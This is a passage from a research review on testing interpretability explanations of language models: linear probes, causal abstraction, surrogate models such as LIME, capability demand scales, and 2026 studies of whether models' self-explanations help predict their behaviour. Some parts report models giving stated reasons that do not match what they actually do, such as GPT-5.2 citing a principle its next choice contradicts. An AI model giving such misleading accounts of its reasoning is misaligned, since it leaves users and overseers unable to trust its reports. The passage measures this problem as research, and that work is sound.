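where the second term penalises long lists and λ sets the size of the penalty. A sparse autoencoder takes a shortcut. It learns a fixed function from y to h during training, and that function can come to depend on which concepts occurred together in the training data.

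In theory, sparse coding, which recovers concepts non-linearly, needs far fewer dimensions than linear recovery. If k of d concepts are present at once, non-linear recovery needs about k · ln(d/k) dimensions and linear recovery needs about (k²/ln k) · ln(d/k), ignoring constant factors. For a million concepts with 100 present at once, that is about 920 dimensions for non-linear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery. A typical language model has around 4,096.

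In simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues withheld certain combinations of concepts from training and tested on those. Sparse coding was about 97% accurate on the new combinations when given the true directions. When it learned the directions from data, it reached 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but only with up to about 500 concepts. With thousands, it learned the directions badly and was less accurate than the probe. The sparse autoencoders had also learned wrong directions, so replacing their shortcut with the full calculation made no meaningful difference.

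There is much less evidence from real models. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.79%, linear probes 95.62% and sparse autoencoders 94.63%. All these tests were in distribution, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. The study makes a good case that a linear probe can fail on a new combination even when the concept is present in the model. No one has yet tested whether sparse coding would predict a language model's behaviour on such combinations.

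### Translating a network into an algorithm

Many explanations claim that a model follows certain steps and represents certain concepts. Researchers often test these claims with causal abstraction. On this approach, a network implements an algorithm if we can translate the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables, so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

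*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple language task in which a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and then has Kristi give a mango to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and the algorithm outputs the other person's name.

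To test this, researchers run the network on a different sentence, in which the first person named is the giver, and save the part of its state that supposedly holds the variable. They then run the network on the Juana sentence and swap in the saved part. With the same change, the algorithm treats Juana as the giver and outputs "Kristi". The trial succeeds if the network also outputs "Kristi", and the explanation's score is the share of trials that succeed.

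The variable rarely sits in a neat set of neurons, so researchers apply an invertible map φ to the network's state h, make the swap in φ(h), and map the result back with φ⁻¹. The map is usually linear, in effect a rotation, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be linear.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect translation exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

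- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

They argue that these conditions are mild. The theorem holds because each input produces distinct activations. A complex enough φ can therefore work like a lookup table, identifying the inputs involved in a swap and choosing activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting.

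The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so they also tried to learn maps from data. With a non-linear φ, they scored 100% on the giving task in language models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the experiments went beyond the theorem's fifth condition. In a small untrained network for comparing pairs of objects, they scored over 80%. A tester can't learn what training produced from an explanation that fits an untrained network this well. The results are also a statistical warning, since an untrained network is a natural baseline.

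Linear maps gave more sensible results. In a language model with 410 million parameters, they approached a perfect score only once training was complete, roughly following the model's own performance. An eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly perfectly at every stage, including before training.

### The same trick as grue

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) call the translations behind the theorem "gerrymandered". They closely resemble Goodman's predicates. If we record when someone first examined each emerald, we can translate "green" and "blue" into "grue" and "bleen" and back without losing any information, so the map is invertible. If any φ is allowed, a network's states can support almost any algorithm, just as past emeralds can support any prediction if any predicate is allowed.

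Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Given two pairs of objects, the task is to answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. One circuit compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Another circuit compares the first pair, works out the final answer directly from all four objects, and copies it to the output. No part of the second circuit holds the result of comparing the second pair, but a translator can reconstruct it, because the second pair matches exactly when the first comparison and the final answer agree. Under this translation, the second circuit implements the first circuit's algorithm.

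They think the circuit does implement the algorithm, in a minimal sense. We can use the translation to work out how to manipulate the circuit and what will happen when we do, although changing a reconstructed variable may mean replacing several of the circuit's parts at once. But they argue that not every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. We almost never want to explain only the behaviour we have already seen, and a contrived translation gives us little reason to expect the algorithm's predictions to hold for other inputs.

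### Should the translation be linear, or just simple?

The obvious reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, and this has some support. If a weighted sum can extract some information, later parts of the network can probably extract it easily too. Linear maps also did worse on untrained models than on trained ones, which is the check that non-linear maps failed. Finally, Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, for example when prices changed from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

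But nobody has shown that networks must store information linearly. Researchers have found small recurrent networks that clearly don't, although Geiger and colleagues knew of no example of a pretrained language model encoding a causal variable non-linearly. If a model did so, a tester restricted to linear maps would wrongly conclude that the variable was absent. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear representations because of their results, but say they can't justify this formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests even a linear map can learn part of the task by itself.

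Linearity also does nothing about confounds. Every lie detector that von Klinski and colleagues tested was linear, and most of them still followed compliance.

A more flexible proposal is to accept any map but penalise complex ones. This raises the question from the old dispute about probes of how much extra accuracy justifies how much extra complexity. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide. Measures of simplicity also depend on the language used to describe the map, as in the emerald example.

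I think both restrictions are most useful to a tester as prior odds. They are a reason to try a linear map first and to be suspicious if only a very complicated one succeeds. The deciding evidence has to come from new cases that differ from the training data in relevant ways. The non-linear maps that Sutter and colleagues learned worked on new sentences if the names had appeared in the maps' training data, but failed when none of the names had. Testing on randomly held-out sentences would have missed this failure, just as rewording the SQuAD prompts would have missed the problem with BoolQ.

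## Replacing the model with a simpler stand-in

A tester can fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original, and examine it instead of searching the original's activations for a concept. A surrogate's fidelity is how often, or how closely, its outputs match those of the original. If a short decision tree agrees with a model on 98% of the requests tested, how well it predicts the model's output on the next request depends on which requests were tested.

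### How LIME explains one decision

Many surrogates follow the recipe of LIME, a method introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME explains a single decision by fitting a simple model to what the complex one does on similar inputs. For a piece of text x, it works like this:

1. List the words in x. This list, x′, is the simplified description that the surrogate will use.
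2. Make a large number of variants by deleting words at random. Each variant z has its own simplified description z′, which records the words that are left.
3. Run the complex model f on every variant and record its output, for instance the probability that it refuses.
4. Give each variant a weight π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a measure of distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls as variants get less like x.
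5. Fit a weighted sum of at most K words, g, to the recorded outputs.

The explanation is the g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

L is the surrogate's error near x, and Ω is a penalty for its complexity. Here Ω is zero if the surrogate uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more.

A simpler stand-in can reveal that a model with a high test score relies on features people didn't expect. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. Their stand-in method, LIME, showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which comes from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were labelled atheism.

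LIME could find the header word because someone had chosen words as the features. For images, the usual features are patches of similar pixels, each either present or greyed out. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that these features can't explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the sepia tone isn't in any particular patch.

The patches can also change when the model's answer stays the same. *Explainers in the Wild* (Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez, 2021) compared explanations of photographs with explanations of blurred, noisy or otherwise distorted copies, using only pairs for which the model gave the same top two labels. The explanations could still differ a lot, partly because the software divided the distorted copy into different patches. On the paper's measure, the average difference was 1,181 with LIME's usual distance D, but 739 and 756 with two distances modelled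 on human vision. More consistent explanations aren't necessarily more accurate, since the model may use different parts of a photograph when it is blurred.

The explanation also depends on the size of the neighbourhood, which someone has to choose. In *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021), Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues fitted surrogates to points within various distances of the same case, using a small example with two inputs. As the radius shrank, the weight on one input went from positive to negative, so readers of different surrogates would make opposite predictions about whether raising that input makes the label more likely. A smaller region (lower "coverage", in their terms) is easier to fit with a simple model, but the explanation then applies to fewer new cases. They recommend fitting surrogates at a range of radii to see where the explanation changes. Random sampling adds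 further uncertainty (*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, 2019), so it is also worth repeating the fit at the same radius.

The family of simple models matters too. Suppose (in an invented example) that a model refuses if a request contains both "steal" and "documents", and never otherwise. Over the four combinations of the two words, weighted equally, the best weighted sum with a constant term is

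g = −0.25 + 0.5 · steal + 0.5 · documents.

The stand-in predicts a 25% chance of refusal for a request with only one of the words, but the model never refuses such a request. The list of features is right, since both words are relevant, but a sum can't express "only if both".

### Brackets and code

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a stand-in that matches a model on familiar inputs still matches it on unfamiliar ones. They simplified one part of a model, left the rest unchanged, and compared the simplified model's answers with the original's.

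Their main task used sequences of nested brackets of 20 types, with at most 10 open at once. After "([", the only closing bracket that can come next is "]", so a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. They trained small two-layer language models on 200,000 such sequences, then scored the models on predicting closing brackets at least ten positions after the brackets they close.

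To look back at earlier brackets, the model uses attention. It computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position and another called a key for each earlier position, and draws most of its information from the positions whose keys best match the query. Plots of these numbers suggested that the model worked much like an algorithm people had already written for the task, which counts how deeply nested each position is and then looks back for the latest opening bracket at the right depth. Friedman and colleagues simplified this second step in three ways:

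- They kept only the few directions along which the queries and keys varied most, using singular value decomposition.
- They replaced every query and key with the nearest of a small set of typical ones.
- They made attention all-or-nothing, so that the best match got all the weight.

They fitted the directions and the typical values to 1,000 training sequences. All-or-nothing attention didn't need any data.

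Four of the 32 directions were enough for the reduced version to agree with the original model on nearly 100% of new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. On sequences with unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the reduced version often gave a different answer, so anyone using it to predict the original would have expected mistakes that the original didn't make.

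The original model was right about 75% of the time on sequences nested more deeply than those in training. A simplified version with eight directions did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original was often right. The simplified version was more useful at shallower depths, where both models tended to make the same mistake of looking two levels too high or too low.

All-or-nothing attention, by contrast, matched the original on every test except deep nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. At those depths the original could give the correct bracket the most weight and still answer wrongly, because it also gave some weight to other brackets. The explanation "it looks at the most recent unmatched bracket" leaves out that extra weight, so it makes the model look more reliable than it is. A tester therefore can't assume that a simplified model will underestimate the original's accuracy.

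An ordinary held-out test would have revealed some of these failures. So many bracket patterns are possible that almost any new sequence from the training source contains an unfamiliar one, and Friedman and colleagues got nearly the same results on a sample of such sequences as on their long sequences with unfamiliar patterns. The near-perfect agreement came from a test set whose sequences used only patterns the model had seen and were much shorter than most training sequences. But a held-out test wouldn't have revealed the failures at greater depths, because the training source never goes deeper than ten.

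The simplified queries and keys seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a depth was odd or even, and blurred the exact depth. This may be because the 1,000 sequences contained no deep nesting, in which case adding deeply nested sequences would help. But a feature can matter for new cases while accounting for little of the variation in the activations, and singular value decomposition would then tend to discard it even with better data.

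They also trained larger, four-layer models to predict the next character of Java functions, and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The only simplification they used here was to reduce the number of directions in one attention head at a time (each layer had four heads, which compute attention separately). Agreement with the original model was lower on the unfamiliar languages than on Java (p ≤ 0.005). There was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

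The gap was largest for characters that repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on these characters to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language, even though the comparison included only characters that the original model predicted correctly. That head appeared to copy earlier text, which requires finding the exact place to copy from. The gaps were smaller for spaces and keywords, probably because nearby text is often enough to predict them.

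These were small models with one simplified part, so the percentages are weak evidence of how large the gap would be for a current language model. Friedman and colleagues suspect that simplifying a whole circuit at once would make the differences larger.

### What a single fidelity score hides

Suppose a surrogate agrees with a model on 98% of familiar requests and 60% of new ones. If q is the share of requests that are new, its overall fidelity is

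F = (1 − q) · 0.98 + q · 0.60.

If a fifth of the requests are new, the surrogate agrees with the model on F = 0.784 + 0.120 = 90.4% of all requests. In a test of 1,000 requests, it would disagree with the model on 16 of the 800 familiar requests and 80 of the 200 new ones, so the new requests would account for 83% of the disagreements.

If only 2% of the test requests are new, the same surrogate scores 97.2%. If an attacker sends only new kinds of request, the surrogate scores 60%. An overall score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing q, which may be very different in the test than in actual use.

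Another surrogate might agree with the model on 91% of familiar requests and 88% of new ones. Its overall fidelity is also 90.4% (0.728 + 0.176). A tester who cares about new requests should clearly prefer this surrogate, but would have to calculate fidelity separately for each group to see that.

The 60% also needs a baseline: if the model refuses 70% of new requests, always predicting refusal beats the first surrogate on them.

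### Fidelity to the model and accuracy about the world

People sometimes use a surrogate to judge whether a model's answers are right, which is a different matter from predicting what those answers will be. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained neural networks to predict quantities such as medical insurance costs and then fitted the best linear surrogate g to each network f. Fidelity was

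λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)),

the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. This is an R² score, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

On the insurance data, the surrogate's fidelity was 0.92. Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87, the surrogate 0.67, and an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the data 0.78. The surrogate lost the network's entire advantage over the linear model and did worse than that model. The size of the loss is a little odd, because if a network had learned the true average cost for every kind of customer, the best linear fit to its outputs would be the same as the best linear fit to the data. The surrogate's shortfall against the linear model must therefore come from the network's errors or from details of the fitting and testing.

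Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, leaving out the tenth of the data with the lowest incomes and the tenth with the highest. The surrogate's fidelity to the network was about 0.65 on held-out data from the middle of the income range, 0.289 at the low end and about 0.65 at the high end. The surrogate predicted prices clearly worse than the network did in the middle of the range, but better at the high end.

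The surrogate's fidelity in the middle didn't carry over to the low end, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to predict the network. At the high end, the surrogate matched the network about as well as before, but the network itself was much less accurate, which matters if the goal is to predict prices.

### Explanations as answers to stated queries

Fidelity always depends on which questions are chosen, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes stating that choice explicitly. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Methods for explaining AI have produced similar artefacts, as when the flexible alignment maps worked on untrained networks.

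The paper treats every explanation as a surrogate and asks researchers to state three things:

- μ, the queries that the explanation should answer and how much each one counts. A query can be about the model's output on some input, or about what would happen if someone changed an internal unit.
- E, the set of explanations they are willing to consider, such as decision trees or linear probes.
- D, the measure of how wrong an answer is.

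If q(C) is the true answer to query q about the model, and S_e(q) is the answer that explanation e gives, the expected error of e is

L_μ(e) = E over q drawn from μ of D(q(C), S_e(q)).

LIME fits this scheme. Its queries are about the model's output on variants of one input, its explanations are short weighted sums, and it measures error by the squared difference. In the two-surrogate example, the score is 90.4% when μ puts a fifth of its weight on new requests.

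If even the best explanation in E has a high error, E is inadequate, as with patches and sepia photographs. If instead several explanations tie for the lowest error, the queries aren't enough to determine which is correct, and statisticians say that the explanation isn't identifiable. More data of the same kind doesn't help, just as another million English requests couldn't rule out "refuses dangerous requests only in English".

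The paper gives a small example that can be restated in terms of refusals. Let X be 1 if a request is dangerous and 0 if it isn't. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the model refuses if either of them is 1. Its refusals could be explained by A, by B, or by both, and all three explanations predict them perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation makes things worse, because it rules out "both", which is correct, and leaves the other two tied.

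An intervention can break the tie. If a researcher forces A to 1 during a harmless request, the model refuses, whereas "because of B" predicts that it will help. Forcing B to 1 rules out "because of A" in the same way. More generally, if at least one explanation answers all the queries perfectly, adding queries cannot enlarge the set of explanations that do so.

Whether such a tie matters depends on what the tester wants to predict. As long as nobody alters the model, all three explanations give the same correct prediction for every request, so the tester can use any of them. If a developer removes unit A to save memory, the predictions differ, since "because of A" predicts that the refusals will stop. The tie between the ruler and poisonous-mushroom explanations is more dangerous, because they give different predictions for ordinary new photographs.

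The paper recommends reporting all the tied explanations instead of picking one. It concedes that the framework doesn't stop researchers from choosing a μ that suits their favourite explanation, although readers can see the choice. Testing is difficult because nobody knows the μ of future use. Testers can get some idea of how well the surrogate would work under a different μ by withholding whole groups of cases when fitting it, then testing it on those groups.

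### Scales that people wrote and that do predict

Some of the best evidence for human-chosen features comes from a large study of this kind, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, or working out what someone else believes. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more". They based the scales on earlier research in human psychology, animal cognition and AI, and deliberately did not fit them to the models available at the time.

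Besides the scales for ability in the usual sense, one scale measures how unusual a question is, since a model may have seen common questions in training. Another measures volume, because ten easy sums in one question are harder to get entirely right than a single sum. The researchers also recorded how hard it would be to guess the answer, which makes 19 numbers per question.

GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five human raters scored a sample to check that the scales made sense to people. The raters' agreement with each other averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86.

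For each of 15 language models, the researchers then trained a predictor to estimate from the 19 numbers whether the model would answer a question correctly. They compared it with a predictor that used word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) and with a Llama model fine-tuned on the full text of the questions. Zhou and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports these average AUCs, which give more weight to the more accurate models:

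| Questions come from | Demand scales | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same tasks as the training questions | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The scales and the fine-tuned Llama predict equally well on familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, the scales are clearly ahead, and the embeddings are slightly worse than guessing. The human vocabulary seems to have left out many of the coincidental patterns that the other predictors picked up. The scales' probabilities were also closer to the truth, with an average error of about 0.04 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.11 for the embeddings and 0.12 for Llama.

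The scales also explain results that a broader description can't. One DeepSeek model correctly answered 90.5% of the school maths questions in GSM8K but only 13.3% of those in a hard olympiad set. "Good at maths" fits the first result but would lead us to expect a much higher score on the second. On the scales, the model's quantitative reasoning ability was 4.5, so it should get about half of the questions at that level right. A typical GSM8K question demands 2, while a typical olympiad question demands about 4 or even 5 on some scales.

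Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for a general audience, says the method predicts performance on unfamiliar tasks, with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure seems to come from the two models' AUCs on familiar tasks, which were 0.882 and 0.870, but an AUC isn't the share of predictions that are correct. On new benchmarks, their AUCs were lower, at 0.826 and 0.818.

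Prediction was weaker for the reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the AUC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail. Current models are much stronger than o1, so the scales would need harder questions, and probably higher levels, to predict their failures well.

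The scales predict whether a model will answer correctly, not whether it will refuse a request or lie. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for such tendencies, but their results don't show that these would work as well. A question tends to be hard for many reasons people already understand, whereas a refusal can depend on how one developer happened to word the training data.

### What people expect without the scales

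People also predict how models will perform without using any scales, and Vafa and colleagues measured how. They define the human generalisation function, b(x | x′, f), as a person's belief, after seeing model f's answer to question x′, that f will answer a different question x correctly. In their survey, people estimated the chance of a correct answer to x before and after seeing the answer to x′.

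For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. BERT, a language model from 2018, could be trained to predict which pairs would lead people to change their estimate, and did so better than larger and newer models. People's expectations are therefore systematic, even where they are wrong.

Wrong expectations affect how well a model performs in use, because people choose what to use it for. If h(x | f) is the share of its use that goes to question x, and t(x, f(x)) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its performance in use is

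Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)).

The model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus gets 67% right if a user gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question. A weaker model that can only do arithmetic gets 100% right if the user realises this and asks it only arithmetic questions. The stronger model can answer every question the weaker one can, yet it does worse in use. Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models where one can answer everything the other can, as long as neither gets everything right or everything wrong. The proof shows only that some pattern of use would reverse the order, so surveys are needed to find out how often this happens.

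Both studies use categories that people understand, but the people in the survey guessed how success on one question relates to success on another, while Zhou and colleagues used each model's own record to estimate how its success relates to a question's demands. This fits the earlier distinction between a missing category and a wrong expectation. It also suggests that such categories are often good enough for predicting success if someone measures how the model's behaviour varies with them. But the studies involved different models and different predictions, so they can't show how much of the advantage comes from measurement and how much from better categories. A direct comparison would give people the demand scores for a set of new questions, ask them to predict a model's answers, and then ask again after showing them the model's measured abilities.

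## Testing explanations given in words

To test an explanation in words, someone has to use it to predict what the model would do next, because the explanation, unlike a surrogate, produces no outputs to compare with the model's. Language models will explain their own answers on request, and several studies from 2026 measured whether those explanations improve a reader's predictions.

### Predicting with and without the explanation

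Researchers call the usual test counterfactual simulatability. It works like this:

1. Ask the model a question x, and record its answer and its explanation.
2. Alter the question to get x′.
3. Show a predictor (a person or another model) the question, the answer and x′, and ask how the model will answer x′.
4. Ask for the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
5. Run the model on x′ and mark both predictions.

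As before, the explanation's worth is the gain in accuracy over many pairs, A₁ − A₀, or the share of errors it removes.

For example, suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to a 24-year-old, with the applicant's irregular income as the stated reason. The test then changes the applicant's age to 45 and keeps the income the same. Someone who has read the explanation will predict another refusal, so if the model approves the loan, the explanation has misled them. Suppose that over 200 such pairs, the person predicts correctly 140 times without the explanations and 158 times with them. The explanations have then raised accuracy by 9 percentage points and cut errors from 60 to 42, a 30% reduction.

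A net gain of 18 correct predictions could come from correcting 18 and making none wrong, or from correcting 40 and making 22 others wrong. The difference matters to anyone who has to rely on a single explanation, so testers should report both counts.

### Three results from 2026

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, from February, has the most favourable results. The researchers turned rows from seven datasets into short descriptions, such as of a patient with chest pain or an employee who might resign. They asked 18 models to choose between two answers and explain the choice. In most datasets, the altered input was another real case that differed in at most two columns. Over 7,000 pairs and five predictor models, the explanations removed 11% to 36.5% of the predictors' errors. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 81.8%.

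The averages combine very different results across tasks. Explanations removed 42.8% of errors on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations increased errors by about 30%. In one dilemma, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 drove straight on, explaining that it avoided taking active measures on principle. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men. A preference for sparing the women would fit both choices, but the stated principle fits only the first.

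All five predictors were wrong about that case. This happened with 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, and the researchers call such explanations highly misleading. The label is a little harsh, because it also covers explanations for cases that the predictors would have got wrong without them.

*Would this change your answer?*, from August, studied surprising behaviour in more open-ended conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B told a user that a piece of code returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. An investigator model proposed edits to the prompt and ran each edited version 30 times. The error appeared in 26 of 30 replies when the code's two parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Predictors had to judge whether an edit like this would change the behaviour.

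Explanations from untrained models did not improve predictions here. Explanations from two Qwen models trained on tens of thousands of the investigator's reports helped only weak predictors. Training the same models to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour worked much better, and both then predicted about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations. A model can apparently learn to predict its own responses without learning to give explanations that help others predict them.

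In January, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested people and machines on yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge. With GPT-4's explanations, the accuracy of 28 people rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 14 correct answers out of 700 that could plausibly be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Explanations that make people this much more confident but barely more accurate could easily lead them to rely too heavily on a model.

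The machine predictors seemed to gain far more, about 30 points for a weaker one and 15 for a stronger one. But they could decline to guess, and the researchers counted that as a wrong answer. In one typical condition, the weaker predictor guessed on 56.6% of questions without explanations and 91.4% with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7%, but its accuracy on the questions where it guessed rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its score would have risen from about 69% to 85%, which is roughly half the reported gain. The people had to guess every time, so their results don't have this problem.

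### Do models know something about themselves?

An explanation could help a predictor just by making a sensible point about the task, which another model could do equally well. To check this, the February researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations removed more errors than the borrowed ones, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the family. This is evidence of some self-knowledge, but the borrowed explanations still provided most of the benefit. For the GPT-5 family, they removed 31.7% of errors, compared with 35.9% for a model's own explanations.

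The August study tested for self-knowledge in another way and found none. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same set of about 24,000 results about Qwen, and then trained both on results about Llama. Neither model predicted its own results better than the other model did.

These findings may be compatible. In February, the outside model had only one of the other model's answers, whereas in August it had learned from thousands of results. A small advantage from self-knowledge could disappear once the outside model has that much evidence. However, the August paper cites earlier work that found an advantage with the same two models, on questions with a hint planted in the prompt. The August researchers aren't sure why their result differs.

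### Does the choice of altered inputs explain the disagreement?

The August researchers suggest that the tasks may explain why their results differ from February's, which seems right but incomplete. In February, predictors saw a short description and chose between two answers, so an explanation that named the important columns added a lot of information. In August, predictors read a whole conversation, which already contained many clues. The August study also selected behaviour for being unexpected, and a model's own account of such behaviour may be less reliable than its account of a routine judgement.

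The strength of the predictors matters too. In February, explanations cut the errors of the three weaker predictors by about a third and those of the two stronger ones by about a quarter. Predictor strength can't be the only factor, since even weak predictors gained nothing from untrained explanations in August.

The two studies also got their altered inputs from very different sources. The January study used seven kinds, three of them written by language models. The researchers prompted these models to write a follow-up question whose answer they could "confidently guess" from the first answer, which favours cases where the model being tested behaves as expected. In the August study, the edits came from the investigator's hypotheses, and the researchers kept only those with a coherent mechanism, to exclude effects such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording.

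Of the three studies, only January's compared several kinds of question with the same explanations. With GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, the stronger predictor gained 1 point on questions with added background facts and 23.4 points on questions where a word like "all" had become "some". Most of that difference again comes from how often the predictor made a guess. A better comparison would score one set of explanations on both February's and August's kinds of alteration, and require a guess every time. Until then, the choice of inputs is a plausible partial explanation of the disagreement.

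A more basic limit of the February design is that it can't reveal whether a model relies on something outside the table of patient data, such as the order in which the description lists the facts. The altered patients differ in columns of that table, such as age and chest pain, and the models write their explanations about the same columns. The test can therefore reveal that an explanation left out an important column. But if every description follows the same template, the order of the facts never varies, and an explanation that ignores it could get a perfect score.

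The August study found a case of this kind. Qwen3-8B was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and mentioned in its reasoning that the show was a big hit. But the model picked the show in 30 of 30 replies when it was first in the list and in only 4 of 30 when it was last. Moving the show separated the effect of position from that of fame, which replacing it with a less famous show would not have done.

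"Position in the list" is an ordinary human category that the model's reasoning left out. Some other influences may be harder to name. When the August researchers put back the edits they had filtered out, the models trained to answer yes or no did better than Opus 4.8 on the edits with the vaguest mechanisms. Their AUCs were 0.848 and 0.852, against 0.822 and 0.811 for Opus. The difference is small, but it suggests that some regularities can be learned even when nobody has a good description of them.

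Tests with planted hints have the opposite problem because the experimenter knows the relevant category in advance. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), Hase and Potts trained models to give reasoning that helps a predictor. According to the August study, their method gained 35 points with planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

### Predictors that bypass the explanation

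A predictor can also do well by solving the task itself. If a classifier labels film reviews correctly nearly every time, a predictor that can read reviews will match its labels without learning anything about the classifier. Hase and Potts warn the predictor in their prompt that assuming the model will answer correctly won't work.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, from September, tested how well language models could predict the outputs of text classifiers, with or without several kinds of explanation. In the most revealing control, the predictor received only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. It still scored above 70% on several datasets.

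The researchers chose the test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. A predictor that scores 70% must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Presumably both systems tend to get the same texts wrong. Adding explanations changed few predictions, and three of the four predictors improved only slightly. In one comparison, an explanation that associated dentists with "teeth" and "D.D.S." scored no better on average than one in which words like "Professor" and "Ph.D." counted against the label "dentist". Explicitly telling the predictor to simulate the classifier generally lowered the scores.

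Replacing class names with labels like "Class_0" stops the predictor from solving the task directly, but it creates another shortcut. The researchers tried an empty explanation that gave only the name of the predicted class, such as "surgeon". It beat every real method because the predictor could use it to work out what "Class_0" meant.

The predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so stronger ones might make more use of explanations. Subtracting the score without explanations corrects for the first shortcut, but a gain near zero could mean either that the explanation is useless or that the predictor is ignoring it.

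### Reasoning, reasons and highlighted text

Hong and Roth's June paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared explanations that models write freely with feature attributions, which rank parts of the input by their influence on the answer, much as LIME does. The researchers put the attributions into words with a template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". Three small models answered questions about 1,204 passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted the models' answers to a second question about each passage.

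| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Reasons the model gave after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential text, rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential single word, in a template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Fluent wording didn't help, and a single word gave too little context. Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning seems to come from the information it gives about the passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama by 24 points and of the other two models by an average of 18.2. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which would help predict any careful reader's answer to a question about the Eastern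 one.

The ranking doesn't hold on other tasks. In January, reasons given after the answer did slightly better than step-by-step reasoning. In February, the Qwen models' short explanations were more useful than their reasoning, which was over five times as long. Testers therefore have to compare formats on each task.

### Designing a test that an explanation could fail

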